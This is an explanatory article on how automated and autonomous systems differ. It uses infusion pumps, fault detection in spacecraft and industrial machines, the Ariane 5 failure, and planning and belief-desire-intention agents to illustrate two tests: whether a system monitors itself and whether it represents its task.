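# What makes an automated system autonomous: self-monitoring and task representation

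## Automation, autonomy and two tests for telling them apart

An automated system is a machine or program that carries out a process by rules its designers fix in advance, with little or no human action while it runs. An autonomous system in some sense directs itself. People usually call lifts, dishwashers and cruise control automated, and often call driverless cars, planetary rovers and software agents autonomous. They disagree about what counts as directing itself, and military doctrine, technical standards and statutes each define it differently. The distinction matters in practice because how engineers test a machine, and whom people blame when it does harm, depend partly on whether they consider it automated or autonomous.

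### Rules, goals and feedback

*Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Hager, Rus and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes automation from autonomy by whether engineers can write all the rules in advance. In automation, they write rules for every input they anticipate. An aircraft's autopilot may have one set of rules, while a factory line may switch between several depending on the product. In most cases, engineers can test the machine against all its inputs, or at least a representative sample. An autonomous system instead receives a goal and some laws it must obey, and reaches the goal without further human input. Engineers couldn't write an explicit rule for every situation it will meet. Examples include a tractor that tills a field while avoiding ditches and fences, and a bricklaying machine that adapts to different sites and materials while following the building code. Hager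 and colleagues add that such a system must detect when its goal conflicts with its laws, and fail gracefully when that happens.

Much automation works by feedback control. A sensor measures some quantity, a controller subtracts the reading from a value someone has set, and an actuator (a motor, valve or heater) works to reduce the difference. Then the cycle repeats. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 18, the difference is 2 degrees, and the heating stays on until the room reaches 20. A toaster with a two-minute timer has no such loop, so it runs for two minutes however brown the bread gets.

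A goal is the state of affairs that a system's actions should bring about. The environment is everything outside the system that affects it or is affected by it. A representation is an internal state that stands for something else, guides action, and can be wrong about what it stands for. Similarly, a street map represents a town, and it is wrong if it still shows a bridge that a flood has washed away.

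Even a thermostat is hard to classify as simply automated or autonomous. Hager and colleagues list it among familiar examples of automation. But in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) credit it with an "admirable degree" of both kinds of autonomy they recognise, as long as it is judged only on its own small task.

### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

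The two kinds of autonomy come from two everyday uses of the word, which joins the Greek words for self and for law or governance. Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as when the French call a person who can live without help *autonome*. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region of a country. Roughly, a self-directed machine chooses what to do. Some researchers, such as Luck and colleagues, require more than freedom from control and treat generating one's own goals as the defining feature of autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues discuss this view and, a little surprisingly, classify it under self-sufficiency.

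A machine can have either property without the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do a good deal on their own, but the agency feared the consequences of a failure and kept a sizeable team of engineers managing them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, where operators don't let a competent machine act on its own. The opposite mistake is over-trust, where operators give a machine more freedom than it can handle. A machine with little of either property is a burden on the people who run it. Even one with plenty of both can cause trouble if the people around it can't see what it is doing or predict what it will do next.

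Both properties also depend on the task and the setting. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010), in *Coactive Design*, give the example of a robot that can find its own way around, but only in an office. They also trace both properties through the history of drones, where engineers first worked to make the aircraft self-sufficient at tasks like stable flight and following waypoints, and attention turned only later to how much operators were willing to let it do by itself. Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos, in *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems*, go further and attribute autonomy to single functions of a machine. A car may drive itself while the passengers still pick the radio station, so "autonomous car" strictly describes only the driving.

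In research on how people and robots work together, the usual definition covers only a part of this. As *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* reports, the field has mostly meant the degree to which a robot runs without continuous supervision or intervention. That has the merit of being countable. Kugele and colleagues divide a stretch of running time into *t* steps, count the steps in which the user gives no input, and take the ratio:

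α = (steps without user input) / *t*

The closer α is to 1, the more autonomous the system. They acknowledge that an alarm clock, which someone sets once and then leaves alone, technically lands near the top of their scale. They set such devices aside as less complex and sophisticated, which they surely are, but the ratio doesn't measure complexity. Measuring intelligence wouldn't obviously fix the problem either. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) quotes Clough's remark that bacteria are quite autonomous despite being stupid, while his three-year-old daughter was very smart but mostly not autonomous.

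### Looking inside the machine

An observer can count a user's interventions without opening the case. Two other tests concern what goes on inside it.

1. Does the system monitor its own operation? That is, does it measure its own hardware, software, resources or timing, evaluate the result, and react when a value goes wrong?
2. Does it represent its task? That is, does some internal state stand for the goal, for the objects and people the task concerns, for what counts as success or failure, or for the limits on how the system may do the job?

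The two tests correspond only loosely to the two everyday senses. A machine that finds its own faults early needs less looking after, and a machine that chooses its means needs something inside it that represents the goal. But a pump that stops and sounds an alarm whenever its battery runs low monitors itself very well and still constantly needs someone to attend to it. Writers also disagree about which test matters for autonomy, and a simple machine makes it easier to see what each one measures.

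### An infusion pump in four versions

FDA, the US Food and Drug Administration, defines an infusion pump in its 2014 guidance for manufacturers as a device that pumps fluids into a patient in a controlled manner. The four pumps below are a constructed example. Each holds a 50 mL syringe of a drug that raises blood pressure, at a concentration of 1 mg per mL. The doctor has ordered 5 mg an hour, so the right rate is 5 mL an hour and the syringe should last ten hours. (The figures are invented for easy arithmetic and aren't clinical advice.)

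- Version A is a timed motor. The nurse enters a rate, and the motor pushes the plunger at the matching speed until the time runs out.
- Version B is the same motor with checks on motor speed, line pressure and battery charge. If any of them leaves its permitted range, the pump stops or sounds an alarm.
- Version C has none of those checks. It holds the drug's identity and concentration, and an upper dose limit of 10 mg an hour.
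- Version D has the checks and the drug data, and it also adjusts the dose to the patient's measured blood pressure.

Most of this has a counterpart in hospitals. According to *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, conventional pumps accepted only a rate in millilitres per hour, and manufacturers began adding dose-checking software at the end of the twentieth century. This software compares what the user enters with a drug library, a stored list of drugs and their permitted doses. *Implementation of Smart Infusion Pumps* lists sensors for air and for pressure in the line, and a backup battery, among pumps' safety features, and describes the dose-checking software as the newer addition. The blood-pressure loop in version D has counterparts among the devices covered by FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*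 (2023), in which a sensor on the patient, a control algorithm and an actuator form a feedback loop. Its examples include systems that change a drug's infusion rate as blood pressure changes. Version C is the least realistic of the four because it omits the self-checks, which it does only to show the second test on its own. FDA's 2014 guidance puts the drug library in the same list of software elements as the alarm handler and the watchdog timer, a device that steps in when the software stops responding.

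#### A wrong rate

A nurse means to enter 5 mL an hour but enters 50. Version A pushes the plunger ten times too fast, and the syringe is empty after one hour.

Version B does the same, and its display shows no fault because every check passes. The measured motor speed matches the speed for 50 mL an hour, the pressure is in range because the line is clear, and the battery is charged. The setting itself is wrong, but B contains nothing to compare it with.

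Version C multiplies the rate by the concentration and compares the result, 50 mg an hour, with the limit of 10. The nurse can override a soft limit after a warning, but must enter an acceptable value if the limit is hard. Version D makes the same comparison, and its feedback loop adds a second safeguard. If the nurse overrides a soft limit, the patient's blood pressure climbs and the loop cuts the rate.

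Errors of this size happen. In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* (2022), Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues reviewed 601 medication error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki and found 21 involving a wrong infusion rate. In one, the order for norepinephrine (a drug that raises blood pressure) was 0.03 mL an hour, and someone programmed 0.3. The researchers then set soft limits at 1.1 times the highest usual dose of each test drug and programmed real pumps for two imaginary babies, of 1 kg and 3.5 kg. The pumps gave no alerts for usual doses and gave alerts for all 32 tenfold errors. They detected 38 of the 64 twofold and fivefold errors but missed the other 26, since twice a low dose can still be permissible. When the researchers swapped the rates of two drugs, only 24 of 98 mix-ups raised an alert.

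So the misplaced decimal point is a favourable case for versions C and D. Errors on ordinary wards may be harder to catch. In a hospital-wide count cited by *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, Husch and colleagues found 37 infusions at the wrong rate and 14 of the wrong drug. They estimated that smart pumps without a link to other hospital systems would have prevented just one of these errors. The estimate covers only one hospital, but it is a reason not to read too much into the Helsinki team's perfect score on tenfold errors, which the researchers had deliberately made large.

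The stored drug data can also be wrong. HSSIB's *Procurement, usability and adoption of ‘smart’ infusion pumps* (2021), a report from England's health safety investigators, describes three overdoses of the painkiller fentanyl in one group of hospitals in 2018. In the first, a doctor used the drug library to give an extra dose of 25 micrograms, and the pump delivered the whole syringe, about 600 micrograms. Someone had entered the wrong concentration when loading the library. A pump calculates the volume to deliver by dividing the dose by the concentration, so if the stored concentration is ten times too low, the pump delivers ten times too much fluid while the dose on the screen stays within its limits. The three critical care units did not all use the same strength of fentanyl, and the hospitals had dropped a plan to standardise it. None of the patients was seriously harmed. The manufacturer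 found no technical failure in the pumps, so self-checks like those in version B would have found no fault.

These three cases are the best reason to count the drug library as a representation. Its contents stand for something outside the pump (the fluid in the syringe), they guide what the pump does, and in these cases they were wrong.

#### A blocked line

Now suppose the nurse has entered the right rate, but the patient rolls over and kinks the tube. Version A's motor keeps pushing against the blockage, and nothing alerts the staff. In version B, the motor stops and an alarm sounds when the pressure in the line passes a threshold. Version C still calculates a dose of 5 mg an hour, well under its limit, so it gives no alert, though the patient is receiving little or nothing. Version D detects the blockage with the same pressure sensor as B.

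The feedback loop would be a poor substitute for that sensor. As the drug wore off, the patient's blood pressure would fall, and the loop would increase the dose even though the tube couldn't deliver it.

| | Does not represent its task | Represents its task |
|---|---|---|
| Does not monitor itself | A, the timed motor: misses the wrong rate and the blocked line | C, drug data only: flags the wrong rate, misses the blocked line |
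| Monitors itself | B, self-checks only: misses the wrong rate, detects the blocked line | D, self-checks, drug data and blood-pressure loop: flags the wrong rate and detects the blocked line |

We can call version B "instrumented automation", which is a descriptive label, not a standard term. It has sensors, logs and self-checks on its own running, but no model of what its task means. The label can also apply to a machine for part of the day. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* describes a unit where nurses ran 11 to 16 per cent of infusions in a basic mode that skips the drug library, partly because the library lacked many of the fluids they were using. During those infusions, a smart pump was working as instrumented automation.

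Some placements in the table are debatable. The table does not count the rate stored in version B as a representation of the task, because the rate serves only as a target for the motor and nothing in the pump connects it with a drug, a dose or a patient. Someone who set the bar lower could count it and move B one cell to the right. It is also debatable where the "self" in self-monitoring ends. The table draws the boundary at the end of the tubing. FDA's 2014 guidance counts the tubing as part of the infusion pump system, which suits the pressure check in version B, but it also counts the patient and the user. On that reading, version D's blood-pressure sensor is another check on the system's own state, and the two tests begin to overlap.

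None of this shows which of the pumps is autonomous. If user input is counted in one-minute steps over a ten-hour infusion, the timed motor has an α of 599/600 when a nurse sets it once and walks away. Versions B and C get the same score if no alarm goes off. Version D seems to fit Hager and colleagues' definition of autonomy best, because it reaches a given goal, a target blood pressure, without further human input. But engineers wrote D's control law in advance and could test it over a representative range of patients, which is how the same definition describes automation.

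## How a system monitors its own operation

The checks in version B of the infusion pump are among the simplest that engineers use. Others test whether software is still running, compare duplicate sensors, or calculate what a reading should be. All of these checks look for faults. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a worn bearing or corrupted code, that can make a component or system fail to do what its specification says. NASA (2012), in a draft handbook on fault management, defines a failure as "the unacceptable performance of an intended function" and a fault as its cause. Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, instead defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of the measurements from acceptable behaviour. Both definitions require someone to specify in advance what the machine should do.

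### Watchdogs and heartbeats

A watchdog timer is a counter, usually in hardware, that runs down to zero. Working software resets it at regular intervals. If the software hangs, the resets stop, the counter reaches zero, and the watchdog restarts the processor. The watchdog's only input is the reset signal, so it can't detect a program that resets the counter on time but calculates wrong results.

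A watchdog timer can also miss a partial failure, because the component that resets it may keep running after another has stalled. Engineers therefore add heartbeats, regular signals that show a component is still running. F Prime, flight software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), collects them on request. NASA JPL's *Health Monitoring Functionality* describes how a health component sends each monitored component a message with a unique key, which that component must send back. The health component counts the cycles that pass without a reply, issues a warning when the count passes one threshold, and reports a fatal error when it passes a second.

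The health component could itself hang, so it also resets a hardware watchdog. NASA JPL's *Svc::Health Component* requires it to do this as long as all the replies arrive within their limits. If the health component stalls, the resets stop and the watchdog triggers a restart. Operators on the ground can change the thresholds or switch the monitoring off, which JPL intends for mission phases when monitoring would interfere.

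AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardises vehicle software, specifies three kinds of supervision. Alive supervision checks that code runs often enough, deadline supervision times the interval between two points in the program, and logical supervision checks that steps run in the right order. None of these checks whether the results are correct, so a brake controller could run every step on time and in order with the wrong wheel size in its memory.

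### Limit checks

Version B's checks on motor speed, line pressure and battery charge are limit checks. Each triggers an alarm or a shutdown if a single measured value leaves its permitted range. Isermann says limit checks are simple and reliable. But they react only to fairly large changes, whether sudden or gradual, and usually can't show which part has failed.

A fixed range can miss a fault because it must be wide enough for everything the machine normally does. Suppose a motor draws 2 amps when idling and 10 at full load, and an engineer sets the limit at 12. If a worn bearing adds 3 amps, the idling motor draws 5 and passes the check. The alarm comes only when the motor is working hard and draws 13, which may be the worst time for an alarm.

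Feedback control makes faults harder to find because the controller compensates for them. If someone leaves a window open in a room with a thermostat, the heating runs for longer and the room stays at 20 degrees. A limit check on the temperature therefore does not detect the fault. The system can detect it only by comparing the temperature with the amount of heat needed to maintain it.

### Comparing redundant channels

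A system can also measure the same quantity through two or more channels and compare the readings. This lets it detect disagreement and, with enough channels, choose which reading to use. If one altimeter reads 1,000 metres and another reads 1,200, at least one is wrong, but the comparison can't show which. A third reading of 1,010 suggests that the error is in the 1,200. Engineers don't have to specify a normal altitude for this method, only how far apart good readings can be.

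The method fails when the channels go wrong together. Three altimeters with the same design error will show the same wrong altitude. One remedy is dissimilar redundancy, where the backup works differently from the original. NASA's software engineering handbook cites the Soyuz spacecraft, which has a ballistic re-entry mode in case it loses its main control of attitude (the direction it points). Even dissimilar channels can share a weakness. The handbook describes a design in which the power for every channel runs through one conduit, so a single cut disables them all.

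A system can also check sensors that measure different things against each other, if a known relationship connects the measurements. Isermann describes a valve that regulates cabin pressure in a passenger aircraft. A motor turns a shaft, and gears reduce its motion by a factor of 2,500 before it reaches the valve's flap. If the shaft has turned 75,000 degrees, the flap should have turned 30. If the flap sensor reads 33, there is a fault in a sensor or the gears. In Isermann's design, the motor's electronics check the shaft sensor separately, so the fault is probably in the flap sensor. When that sensor fails, the controller can use the shaft position instead.

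### Predicting the reading

The 3-degree difference is a residual, the measured value minus the value a model predicts. Model-based fault detection continuously calculates residuals, using equations that describe how the machine behaves, and raises an alarm if a residual exceeds a threshold.

One of Isermann's equations for the valve's motor predicts its voltage:

predicted voltage = *R* × current + *k* × speed

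Here *R* is the electrical resistance, and *k* relates the motor's speed to the voltage it generates as it turns. Let *R* be 1 ohm and *k* be 0.05 volts per radian per second (again, invented figures). At 2 amps and 400 radians per second, the model predicts 2 + 20 = 22 volts. If a damaged winding raises the resistance to 2 ohms, the same current and speed require 24 volts, and the residual is 2 volts. A limit check that allowed up to 28 volts would pass both readings. The model can detect the smaller fault because its prediction changes with the speed and the load.

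A single residual rarely identifies the fault. A voltage sensor that reads 2 volts too high would produce the same residual as the damaged winding. Isermann's system therefore calculates four residuals, each from a different selection of measurements, and uses their pattern to help identify the fault. It also re-estimates the motor's resistance and two other properties from the measurements. Even so, higher resistance and a bad voltage sensor differ in only one symptom. With eight symptoms and a set of diagnostic rules, the system could distinguish ten faults. Detection took about 8 milliseconds of calculation on a small microcontroller. The estimates require some variation in the voltage, so when it is nearly constant, Isermann suggests applying a short test signal to the motor.

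This monitoring depends on the quality of the model. Simani considers modelling uncertainty unavoidable in real industrial systems, so engineers must weigh it against sensitivity to faults. Any effect that the equations leave out, such as grease thickening in the cold, produces a residual even when the motor is healthy. The model also covers only the valve, so if the cabin-pressure controller commands the wrong position and the valve moves there smoothly, all four residuals stay near zero.

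### Where to set the threshold

Rigatos (2011), in *Fault Detection and Isolation for Industrial Systems*, identifies generating residuals and choosing a threshold as the two main issues in statistical fault diagnosis. Choosing a threshold is difficult because measurements contain noise, so even a fault-free motor has residuals that fluctuate around zero.

Suppose the noise in the voltage residual follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (σ, a measure of its usual spread) of 0.5 volts. A common choice is to sound the alarm beyond three standard deviations, here 1.5 volts in either direction. Noise alone crosses that limit in about 0.27 per cent of samples. That sounds rare, but a monitor that takes ten samples a second takes 36,000 an hour:

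36,000 × 0.0027 ≈ 97 false alarms an hour

The usual remedy is to raise an alarm only when several samples in a row cross the limit. If the errors are independent, the chance that three successive samples all cross it is 0.0027³, or about 2 in 100 million. That gives roughly one false alarm every 1,400 hours.

Waiting for three consecutive samples over the limit delays the alarm by at least 0.2 seconds, the time two more samples take to arrive. The delay can be longer because noise can push a sample back under the limit during a real fault, which restarts the count. The table gives the average wait for an alarm under the same assumptions.

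| Voltage error caused by the fault | Alarm at the first sample over the limit | Alarm after three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 volts (4σ) | 0.1 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 1.5 volts (3σ) | 0.2 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 1 volt (2σ) | 0.6 seconds | 30 seconds |

NASA uses the term "time to criticality" for the time a failure takes to do irrevocable damage to one of the system's objectives. The system must detect the failure and respond within that time. Half a minute may be acceptable for a slowly wearing motor but is far too long for a rocket that is turning the wrong way.

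The figure of one false alarm in 1,400 hours is also optimistic, because errors are often not independent. Whatever disturbs one sample usually lasts longer than a tenth of a second. The motor may be vibrating, a filter may carry part of each error into the next sample, or the model may be inaccurate during every fast movement. Suppose once a sample is over the limit, the next one has an even chance of being over it too. Three in a row then occur about 97 × ½ × ½ ≈ 24 times an hour. Requiring five in a row only reduces this to about 6 times an hour.

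Engineers can use statistics to measure how often a given threshold causes false alarms and how much it delays detection. They can't use statistics alone to decide which of these matters more, because that depends on what the machine is for. They have to make that decision before they write the threshold into the software.

### Autonomic computing

When a system raises an alarm, someone still has to work out what to do about it. In 2001 IBM argued that large computer systems were becoming too complex for people to install, tune and repair by hand, and proposed that the systems should do much of this themselves. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) set out how they could do so. The term "autonomic" comes from the autonomic nervous system, which governs heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. An autonomic system manages itself by configuring, optimising,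 repairing and protecting its own components.

Its basic unit is a managed element, such as a server or a database, together with an autonomic manager, the software that looks after it. The manager repeats four steps, all of which draw on a shared store of knowledge. Sterritt, Hinchey and colleagues, in *Sustainable and Autonomic Space Exploration Missions*, quote a typical policy for such a system: on purchases, the best customers should get an average response time of one second or less. With that policy, one pass through the loop might go like this:

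1. Monitor. The manager collects response times and finds an average of 1.4 seconds.
2. Analyse. It compares the average with the policy and traces the delay to an overloaded database server.
3. Plan. It selects a change that should help, such as starting a second server and dividing the requests.
4. Execute. It makes the change, and the next round of monitoring shows whether the average has fallen.

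The shared knowledge would include the policy, a record of which components depend on which, and the history of earlier problems. A limit check with an automatic shutdown is a minimal version of the same loop, in which the analysis is a single comparison and the plan is fixed in advance.

Kephart and Chess list four properties that the loop should give a system:

- Self-configuration: a new component registers itself, and the rest of the system adapts to it.
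- Self-optimisation: the system keeps adjusting its own settings, of which a large database may have hundreds, to improve speed or cost.
- Self-healing: it detects, diagnoses and repairs local faults in hardware and software.
- Self-protection: it defends itself against attacks and against failures that spread from one component to the next.

The paper's main example of healing is an upgrade to an accounting system. Minutes after the system installs five new modules, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. A diagnostic program then combines the log files with a map of the modules' dependencies and infers that one of the three caused the errors. It sends a report to a human developer, who fixes the module.

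These tests, which programmers call regression tests, go further than a watchdog or a voltage residual because they examine the accounts the system produces. But they generally check that new software still gives the results people expected from the old. If the old version calculated a tax wrongly and nobody noticed, the new version may have to repeat the mistake to pass.

In Kephart and Chess's account, administrators set the goals as policies, and the system works out the details. Kephart and Chess expect this to reduce human error overall but to "greatly magnify the consequences" of any mistake in the goals. Under the one-second policy, for example, a server that answered every purchase with an instant error message would have an excellent response time, and a manager that measured only response time would not intervene.

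Kephart and Chess saw the problem and wanted autonomic systems to reject goals that are inconsistent, implausible or dangerous. They write that when other safeguards fail, a system should rely on "deep-seated notions of what constitutes acceptable behavior". They don't explain where those notions would come from, and it is hard to see how closer monitoring of the servers could supply them.

### Fault recovery on a spacecraft

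Spacecraft had some of these abilities well before IBM named them. A radio signal takes minutes to arrive from Mars, and a craft behind a planet can't communicate with Earth, so a spacecraft often has to deal with a fault before any engineer hears of it. NASA's handbook distinguishes several stages. Detection establishes that something unexpected has happened, and isolation narrows down where the cause may lie. A response is then meant to keep or regain control of the craft, and recovery restores the functions it needs for its goals.

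Suppose a spacecraft's gyroscope, which measures rotation, starts to drift. The software uses the gyroscope's readings to predict the craft's attitude, then compares the prediction with the attitude measured by a star tracker, a camera that determines attitude from the positions of stars. If the difference between the two, called the residual, stays above a threshold for long enough, the software registers a fault. Readings from a second gyroscope are consistent with the star tracker's, so the software isolates the fault to the first gyroscope. It then switches to the second gyroscope, turns the craft back to its target and resumes the observation.

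If the cause is unclear or the backup also fails, the craft usually enters a safe mode. *Autonomic Management of Space Missions*, by Hinchey, Rash and colleagues, describes a kind of case that has occurred in practice. A solar flare makes the upper atmosphere denser, and the extra drag pushes a satellite in low orbit out of its proper attitude. The satellite detects the excessive deviation and enters safe-hold, in which it saves power and turns its solar panels towards the Sun. The paper also describes recovery from radiation damage, in which the craft detects that its software is corrupt and restores the affected code, perhaps with a copy from mission control or another spacecraft. The paper uses "autonomic" for this kind of self-care and "autonomous" for reaching goals without human intervention.

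Engineers who measure how well fault management performs, including Haste and Moore, describe it as a control loop around the other control loops. Its purpose is to preserve the system's ability to achieve its goals. In safe mode, however, a spacecraft temporarily suspends its current goal. It stops making observations and does what is needed to survive until engineers on the ground can help.

For most of a mission this is a sensible trade. But a craft may get only one chance to fire its engine and enter orbit around a planet, and if it stops the engine and turns towards the Sun, it flies past. The right response to the same gyroscope fault therefore depends on the phase of the mission. The residual doesn't show which response is right, so mission planners have to write rules for each phase into the fault-management software.

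NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) similarly separates fault response from mission planning. It defines fault response as restoring the normal configuration, or the best one still possible. Choosing a new observation after an instrument breaks counts as mission planning, because the choice depends on what the scientists want to learn as well as on which parts still work.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

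The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about half a minute after liftoff on 4 June 1996. An independent board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to two units that were monitoring themselves as their specification required.

The units were inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's attitude and movement. The two had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other ran as a backup. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the backup.

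Each unit also ran an alignment function, which works out which way is down and which way is north while the rocket stands on the launch pad. Its results are meaningless once the rocket is moving, but the engineers had set it to run until about 40 seconds into the flight. On the earlier Ariane 4, a late pause in the countdown could otherwise have meant repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets could share software.

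The failure then ran as follows:

1. The alignment function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the value was much higher than the software's designers had expected.
2. The software tried to convert the value to a 16-bit whole number, which can't be larger than 32,767. The value didn't fit, and the conversion raised an error.
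3. The backup unit reported a failure and shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.
4. The active unit sent the main computer a diagnostic pattern, a code for engineers to read. The main computer processed it as flight data.
5. The data appeared to show that the rocket had swung off course. The main computer turned the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
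6. The rocket veered until air pressure tore off its boosters, which correctly triggered its self-destruct system.

By the report's timings, the alignment function would have stopped by itself about ten seconds after the error.

Much of the self-monitoring worked. The software detected the error, reported it and saved a record, which investigators later read from the recovered memory. It then shut the processor down, as the specification required for any error of this type. Lions attributes that rule to a habit in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures. If a chip burns out in one unit, switching to its twin is the right response. But here the hardware in both units was working, and the twin had already failed for the same reason because it was running the same software in the same rocket.

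The rule that shut the unit down in step 3 included no knowledge of the task. It was the same whichever function raised the error, and whether the rocket was on the pad or in the air. Two facts about the flight would have changed the response. First, the alignment function had no use after lift-off, so the unit could have dropped it and carried on. Second, the rocket couldn't fly without attitude data, and a unit can't recover that data by restarting in mid-air, so a best estimate would have been better than none. Lions singles out the shutdown as the decision that "finally proved fatal".

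In step 4, the main computer steered the rocket by an error code as if it were attitude data. A plausibility check might have rejected the code, because a rocket can't swing far off course in a fraction of a second. But both units had already stopped, so the main computer had no correct attitude data to use instead. Lions considers the loss of the mission inevitable once both units had stopped.

The units may not have needed an internal model of the flight to avoid this error. Lions recommends switching off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data. Engineers can write both rules in advance, and the first would have prevented this error. The engineers could also have protected the conversion itself. They had identified seven variables at risk of this kind of error but protected only four, partly to keep the processor's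 workload under 80 per cent and partly because they believed the other three values could not grow too large. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked that belief against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

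## How a system represents its task

Ariane 5's engineers could have saved the rocket with one or two more rules, but engineers can't always foresee which rules a machine will need. They can instead give it a description of its task and let it work out what to do. The most explicit way to do this is automated planning. Engineers write down facts about the world, the result they want and the actions available, and the software searches for a sequence of actions that produces the result.

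### Planning a delivery

A planner represents its task as a state, a goal condition and a set of actions. The state lists the facts that hold now, and the goal condition lists the facts that must hold at the end. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the machine can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. This scheme comes from STRIPS, a planner that Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971 while working on Shakey, an early mobile robot.

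Suppose a robot has to take a parcel from room 1 to room 4. At the start, the robot and the parcel are both in room 1 and the gripper is empty. The goal condition is "the parcel is in room 4". The robot has three actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the parcel in room X | The robot and the parcel are in X, and the gripper is empty | The robot holds the parcel, which no longer counts as being in X |
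| Move from room X to room Y | The robot is in X | The robot is in Y and no longer in X |
| Put down the parcel in room X | The robot is in X and holds the parcel | The parcel is in X and the gripper is empty |

We can find the plan by working backwards from the goal:

1. Only one action makes "the parcel is in room 4" true, which is putting it down there. That requires the robot to be in room 4 and to hold the parcel.
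2. Moving to room 4 meets the first requirement, and picking up the parcel in room 1 meets the second.
3. The robot can only pick up the parcel while it is still in room 1, so the pick-up must come before the move.

The plan is therefore to pick up the parcel, move to room 4 and put the parcel down.

Now suppose the parcel slips out of the gripper as the robot crosses room 2. The robot detects the loss and stops. The rest of the plan is useless because the robot no longer holds anything to put down. The planner starts again from the new state, in which the robot and the parcel are both in room 2 and the gripper is empty. The goal hasn't changed, so the new plan is to pick up the parcel in room 2, move to room 4 and put it down. Nobody had to write a rule for parcels dropped in room 2. A robot with a fixed list of commands would have carried on to room 4, opened its empty gripper and finished.

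Real planning problems are too large to solve by hand. *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System* (Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty, 2008) describes a planner for small unmanned helicopters that deliver relief supplies after a disaster. One of its actions is to fly without cargo to a carrier, a platform that holds several boxes. The action needs a starting point and a destination, each with two coordinates. If the area is 10,000 metres square and the map has a resolution of one metre, each coordinate has 10⁴ possible values, so this action has 10¹⁶ versions.

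The planner never lists them all. It searches forward from the current state and uses extra rules to discard unpromising plans early. One rule allows a helicopter to move a box only if the box is not yet close enough to its destination or is temporarily in the way. People would consider this too obvious to mention, but without it a planner can waste time on plans that move boxes for no reason.

### Beliefs, goals and intentions

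The planner's state is only a record and can be wrong. If someone moves the parcel to room 3 while the robot is charging, the record still has it in room 1. One family of designs makes this explicit by storing beliefs, desires and intentions separately. Beliefs are the system's records of how things are, desires are the states it should bring about, which engineers often call goals, and intentions are the plans it has committed to. The terms come from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on human action. Rao and Georgeff (1995) argue that a system needs all three to act appropriately in some practical settings. They describe an air-traffic management system built this way, which was then on trial at Sydney airport.

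Such an agent repeats a cycle:

1. It updates its beliefs from sensors and messages.
2. It looks for plans that could achieve its goals if those beliefs are true.
3. It selects a plan and stores it as an intention.
4. It carries out the next step.
5. It drops any intention that it has achieved or can no longer achieve.

Although a planner can calculate a plan from beliefs and goals, an agent also needs intentions, because planning takes time and the world changes in the meantime. Designers have to decide how firmly the agent should keep those intentions. An agent that reconsidered every option after every step might hardly move, while one that never reconsidered would keep trying to deliver a parcel that had been destroyed. Under blind commitment, an agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. Under single-minded commitment, it also gives up when it believes success is impossible,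 so it would abandon the destroyed parcel. Under open-minded commitment, it also gives up when the goal lapses, for example because the sender has cancelled the delivery.

Goals also determine which facts are worth recording. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, considers a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. If people want to cross, the car must slow down regardless of how many there are or what colour their shirts are. If the car also has the goal of saving time, shirt colour is still irrelevant, but the number of people becomes relevant because a large group takes longer to cross and a detour may be quicker.

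Rakow's cars choose actions according to what they believe, and their beliefs can be false. In one of her examples, a car whose colour perception of distant objects isn't working has to decide whether to turn right before another car has passed. Its sensor readings fit several situations. The car can't wait until it is certain, because doing nothing in traffic also has consequences.

### Checking the effect on the world

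A system that plans also needs to check whether its plan is working. Bjäreland (2001), in *Model-Based Execution Monitoring*, defines execution monitoring as comparing the measured effects of a controller's actions with the effects that a model predicts. Researchers first applied the idea in artificial intelligence to the robot Shakey, around 1970. Bjäreland contrasts it with diagnosis, which typically looks for a failed physical component. When the parcel slips in room 2, every component works and the gripper motor has run normally, so only a check that the robot is holding the parcel detects the problem.

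Kvarnström and colleagues write such checks as formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must be true and when. Their helicopters are designed to pick up boxes with an electromagnet on a winch. When a helicopter starts to attach itself to a box, the monitor starts to check this formula:

♦[0, 5000] □[0, 1000] attached(heli1, box7)

The diamond means "at some point in this interval", the square means "throughout this interval", and the times are in milliseconds. The formula therefore requires the box to stay attached for at least one second, starting within five seconds.

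Suppose the magnet grips the box at 2 seconds and loses it at 2.6. The box was attached for only 0.6 seconds, which is too short, but there is still time for another attempt. The magnet grips again at 4.8 seconds and loses the box at 5.3. It is now too late for a new period to begin, so the monitor reports a failure. After each reading, the monitor reduces the formula to the part that still has to be checked, so it doesn't need to store the whole history. It reports a failure as soon as no future readings could make the formula true.

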